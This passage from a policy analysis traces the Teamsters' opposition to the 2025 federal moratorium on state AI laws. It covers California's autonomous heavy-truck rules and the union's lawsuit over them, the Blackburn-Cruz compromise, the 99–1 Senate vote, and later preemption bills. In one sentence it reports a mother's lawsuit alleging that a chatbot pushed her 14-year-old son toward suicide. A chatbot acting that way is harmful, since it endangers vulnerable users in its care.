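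The union's largest setback came in California, through regulation rather than legislation. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) removed its ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Before applying to deploy heavy trucks commercially, a manufacturer must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these rules as the most comprehensive of their kind in the country. The moratorium would probably have suspended AI-specific requirements like these. If California had accepted the pause in 2025, companies might have brought in heavy driverless trucks sooner and without the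 mileage requirement.

Teamsters California, which represents 250,000 workers, responded that the legislature should decide on a change this large. On 5 August it sued the DMV in Alameda County, mainly on procedural grounds. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic study, the standardized regulatory impact assessment, for any rule with $50 million or more in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and skipped the study. The union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million, or almost $576 million including indirect costs, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

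Much of the union's figure is money that companies would spend on buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers to enter the state. This fits the legal test, which counts benefits as well as costs, but the union is therefore relying on the industry's investment to show that the rule is a major one. The union also objects to the DMV's claim that the rules would not eliminate any jobs. That claim is plausible for the first year, when the trucks must carry safety drivers, but much less plausible over the longer period in which the union warns that driverless trucks could eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs. The Teamsters (2026) added that the DMV had failed to consider the risk to other motorists from trucks that companies are still testing.

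Mark Dalton conceded in the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that the procedural complaint "may have merit", but he thought repealing the rules went too far. He argued that the union wanted a return to the old ban and had not asked for the missing assessment. Riquelmy's account of the complaint partly contradicts this, because the union also asked the court to declare the rules major, which would require the DMV to carry out the assessment. Dalton also accused the union of hiding an argument about jobs behind safety, although its announcement of the lawsuit called driverless trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods.

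His historical comparison is to the early Teamsters, who drove horses. When motor vehicles arrived, the union retrained its members and organized the new drivers. But those vehicles still needed drivers. Driverless trucks create work for technicians and remote staff, whom the union could organize, but it has no reason to expect as many of those jobs as there are drivers now.

The lawsuit did not stop the program. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that within days the DMV issued its first permits for heavy trucks, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. According to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, the case was still pending and testing was going ahead on 18 August. The DMV's rules require that testing to start with a safety driver aboard. If the union wins, the old ban could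 return, but the DMV could complete the study and adopt the same rules again. A new governor could give the union a more lasting victory. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and during the campaign to succeed him, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the heavy-truck rules if elected.

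## The labor coalition and the 99–1 vote

Most of organized labor opposed the moratorium, but the Teamsters campaigned against it separately. The letter that the AFL-CIO (2025) sent to senators on 18 June carries 33 names, including the autoworkers, the steelworkers and the NFL Players Association, but not the Teamsters. The Teamsters left the AFL-CIO on 25 July 2005, according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union (2005), a reform group within the union, and then helped found a rival federation. Three of their partners in that federation, the service employees (SEIU), the food and commercial workers and UNITE HERE, signed the 2025 letter. The SEIU had rejoined the AFL-CIO in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but the Teamsters had not.

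That history probably explains most of the union's absence. Politics may explain some of it too, since the AFL-CIO opposed the whole budget bill and the Teamsters did not.

### The unions' letters

The Teamsters were also nearly absent from one of the broadest joint letters, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which more than 130 organizations signed. It was dated 25 June, the same day as O'Brien's letter. The SEIU and the teachers' union AFT signed as national organizations, but only one branch of the Teamsters, Local 70, signed. The signers told senators that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable", which ruled out the kind of deal that Cruz offered four days later. They wrote about hiring, housing, health care and children, but not driverless vehicles.

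In its letter, the AFL-CIO went through the economy industry by industry. It began with transportation, warning that AI could remove "the human in charge" at the public's expense. It then cited secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules, employers who monitored warehouse workers in bathrooms, and the copying of performers' likenesses. It also argued that nobody could predict what AI would do to people in the next year, let alone in ten. This is a good argument against a ten-year ban, though a weaker one against a short pause.

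The federation's Transportation Trades Department (TTD), which represents 38 unions, focused on safety. In *Support Cantwell-Markey Amendment #2763 striking federal AI moratorium* (Regan, 2025), its president told senators that transportation workers and passengers faced many new risks and that states should be free to respond while Congress had not. He did not mention lost jobs. He was more concerned with how the provision would work, and argued that the Commerce Secretary could use broadband money against states that protected their citizens.

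The West Coast longshore union, the ILWU, came closest to the Teamsters' position. Its president, Olvera (2025), wrote on behalf of more than 40,000 workers that AI was disrupting jobs in ports, warehouses and hospitals, and asked senators to "stand up for state rights and working people". Like the Teamsters, he wrote as if the ban would bind every state, although by then states could decline it.

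### Opponents outside labor

Like the unions, many state officials and some parents opposed the moratorium. Attorneys general of both parties from 40 states and territories had written to congressional leaders in May, according to PBS, and more than 260 state lawmakers signed a separate letter, according to MeriTalk. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, came out against the provision. Parents whose children had died after online harm also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

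On the right, the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, the activist Mike Davis and the Heritage Foundation campaigned against the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists Heritage among the opponents, alongside the liberal Center for American Progress. These conservative opponents mattered more to the vote count than most unions did, because Democrats were already united and only Republican votes were in doubt.

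The Republicans who opposed the pause were going against powerful people in their own party. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

On 29 June, Cruz announced a deal with Marsha Blackburn, one of the three Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium. The compromise cut the ban from ten years to five. It still applied only to states that accepted a share of the new $500 million, according to eWeek's *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*. It also listed generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business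 practices, and people's names and likenesses.

Blackburn wanted above all to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to imitate an artist's voice without consent. She also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in the AI policy newsletter Transformer (*Who really won the moratorium fight?*).

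However, the exemption let a state enforce one of these laws only if the law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis concluding that the text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate.

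LawAI gave two reasons to doubt that the condition applied only to the last item in the list, the common law, as a defender of the deal could argue. First, a comma separated the condition from the list, which suggested that the condition governed every item. Second, the common law is general by nature, so a special test for whether it singled out AI made little sense.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new wording as adding a few examples of laws that were already exempt. It also quoted the end of the condition, which referred to what would "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of a law. A state could have argued from this phrase that a burden is not undue if the law cannot work without it. But that argument addresses only half of the test, because a law against voice cloning burdens AI more than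 other technology however carefully a legislature writes it.

### Why unions called it worse

The AFL-CIO attacked the deal the next morning on different grounds. Its director of government affairs, Calemine (2025), told senators that the compromise, Amendment 2602, was "dangerously worse than the original version in a big way". Cruz's June drafts had exempted the common law regardless of how much it burdened AI. Under the amendment, a company sued for fraud, negligence or invasion of privacy could argue that the suit burdened its AI too heavily. Regan objected to the same clause on behalf of TTD because he read it as making states and consumers prove that a law was not too burdensome.

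Calemine was right that the clause would have given companies a new defense, which a family suing over a crash with a driverless truck would have had to contest in court. But LawAI's reasoning suggests that the defense would seldom have succeeded against ordinary negligence claims, because the common law treats truck makers much like anyone else. It is therefore doubtful that the clause would have done more harm than the five years it was traded for.

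The clause hardly mattered to the Teamsters' main purpose, because neither the old text nor the new one would have protected a human-operator requirement. The compromise would have suspended such a law for five years instead of ten, an improvement that still would not have satisfied a union trying to pass these laws immediately.

On 30 June the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected statements against the compromise from the AFL-CIO, TTD, the ILWU and about twenty other critics. It included none from the Teamsters, although the committee's Democrats had quoted the union in their earlier list of opponents. The omission is not evidence that the union accepted the deal, since O'Brien had asked senators to remove the provision and a shorter ban did not meet that request.

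### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

Through Monday, 30 June, advocacy groups passed LawAI's analysis on to Senate leaders. Bannon and Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. On Bannon's program, they warned of a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the protections for children and artists. Davis also claimed to have urged President Trump not to endorse the deal. Cruz, however, said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

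Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had meanwhile filed Amendment 2763 to remove the moratorium entirely. The AFL-CIO and TTD asked senators to vote for it. But it was a Democratic amendment to a Republican bill, and senators were rejecting those one after another.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. She then joined Cantwell in proposing the same removal of the moratorium under her own name, which let Republicans vote against it without voting for a Democrat's amendment.

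Cruz withdrew the compromise, which he said could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and he blamed opponents including China, Governor Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, an Associated Press report, noted that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed him. He also left out the Teamsters, but he was naming opponents whom Republicans already disliked, so the omission is poor evidence of how much the union mattered.

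The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but she asked for a roll call, Axios reported. Voting opened at 4:09, and at 4:24 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. The Congressional Record (2025) lists it as Blackburn Amendment No. 2814 and the roll call as Vote No. 363.

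Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the broader budget bill and had just announced that he would not run again. Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House passed it on 3 July and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

### The union's claim of credit

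Late in 2025 the Teamsters ran an email campaign asking supporters to write to Congress about a new attempt at preemption. The union compared the attempt to the AI provision that "Teamsters got removed" from the budget bill by a 99–1 vote. The Stand (2025), a labor news site in Washington State, reprinted the appeal in December.

This claim is too strong if taken literally. The Teamsters joined the public fight six days before the vote, after three Republican senators had already declared against the moratorium. The decisive event was Blackburn's change of mind on 30 June, and the known reasons for it have little to do with trucking. In her own account, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), Blackburn cited children, recording artists, 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, but did not mention unions or jobs.

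Other accounts of the vote also focus on people and groups besides the Teamsters. Transformer gave much of the credit to LawAI, the advocacy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Bannon and Davis. Its author follows AI safety groups closely, so he was more likely to notice their work than a union's. Axios emphasized Republicans who valued their own states' AI laws or feared for their broadband grants. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Blackburn's withdrawal followed protests from child-safety advocates, governors and House Republicans.

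The best evidence of the union's influence comes from The Markup, a technology news organization. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told it that pressure from a wide range of groups was key, and the article gave the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as examples. It also reported that some Republican dissenters had argued that the ban would endanger jobs. The Teamsters made the same argument, but those Republicans could have reached it on their own. After the vote, Cantwell listed "safe autonomous vehicle laws" among the things that states could now provide, which suggests that the union's issue had at least become part of the case against the moratorium.

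The Teamsters were probably a useful member of a coalition that would likely have won without them. They gave Republicans a labor argument from a union that had recently been friendly to their party, which the AFL-CIO could not do while it opposed the entire bill. None of these accounts names a senator whose vote the union changed. The union could have persuaded senators in private, but the claim that it "got" the provision removed would need evidence that it changed votes.

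### What the tally measured

The Senate was more divided over state AI laws than the 99–1 vote suggests, and most senators who voted against the moratorium were not rejecting preemption itself. In its November 2025 analysis *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress argued that the moratorium failed because of how Cruz had to write it. To satisfy the rules of reconciliation, he tied a regulatory ban to broadband money, and each revision introduced vague wording that alarmed another group.

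The center's caution about the tally is more credible because the center opposes preemption and had reason to treat the vote as a final verdict, as other opponents did. Cruz's conduct also supports that caution. He voted to remove his own proposal because it had already lost, and he soon promised to bring it back. There would have been no count at all if Blackburn had accepted a voice vote.

Blackburn had not rejected preemption either. She said that states should keep their powers "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as her own bills on children's safety and online privacy. Only hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked as though it might survive, as Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media remarked. A vote on the compromise with Blackburn's support would have been close, and several of the 99 senators would have voted the other way.

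Transformer went further and speculated that a ban limited to state laws on extreme AI risks would have passed. The tally doesn't measure support for each issue, because senators voted on deepfakes, children, musicians, trucks and broadband all at once. They never voted separately on whether states should be able to require a driver in an automated truck, so the result doesn't show how many of them would have agreed with the Teamsters about that.

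### Preemption after the vote

After the 99–1 vote, House Republican leaders looked for another way to pass preemption. By 17 November 2025 they were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Because a defense bill does not go through reconciliation, supporters of preemption would not have had to tie it to the budget, but they would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

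The unions responded much as they had in June, but now they also cited the 99–1 vote. AFL-CIO president Elizabeth Shuler wrote to House members on 20 November that it was "outrageous" to reopen the matter within months of that vote (AFL-CIO, 2025). The ILWU (2025) objected that Congress was acting under time pressure and without open debate. As before, the Teamsters campaigned on their own, and Local 70 was the only part of the union to sign the coalition's letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). In a separate labor letter of 3 December, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the AFT, the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a California labor group, warned of "dangerous autonomous vehicles without proper oversight", language similar to O'Brien's.

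The national Teamsters relied on their email campaign, which was more open about the union's interest than the June appeal had been. The union told supporters that preemption would "kill the Teamsters ongoing work in state legislatures". Congress left preemption out, and McDermott's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation* counts this as the second bill of 2025 from which legislators excluded it.

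Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 with Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. The order directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of those laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that it also provides for conditions on states' eligibility for BEAD money. The use of broadband funding as leverage had already troubled senators in June.

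An executive order is weaker than the moratorium would have been. The law firm Proskauer advised employers that the order did not immediately affect existing AI laws, and Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that a president cannot preempt state law by himself. A state can keep enforcing its rules while it fights the task force in court. But legislators may hesitate to pass the new laws a union wants if doing so could draw a lawsuit or lose the state a grant.

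Since then, proposals in Congress have paired limits on state AI laws with federal rules, which the moratorium did not include. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 pause, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In July the two backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which set uniform standards for developers of the most advanced models and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators still had a draft that would override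 state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By the end of the year the most prominent bills had moved away from preemption. In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal floor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Two stronger bills followed, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stricter state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

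None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes another plain moratorium unlikely. But Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats will consider preemption if federal rules come with it. The bills deal with the most advanced AI models, so even if one passes, Congress will still have to decide separately whether states may require a person in a driverless truck.
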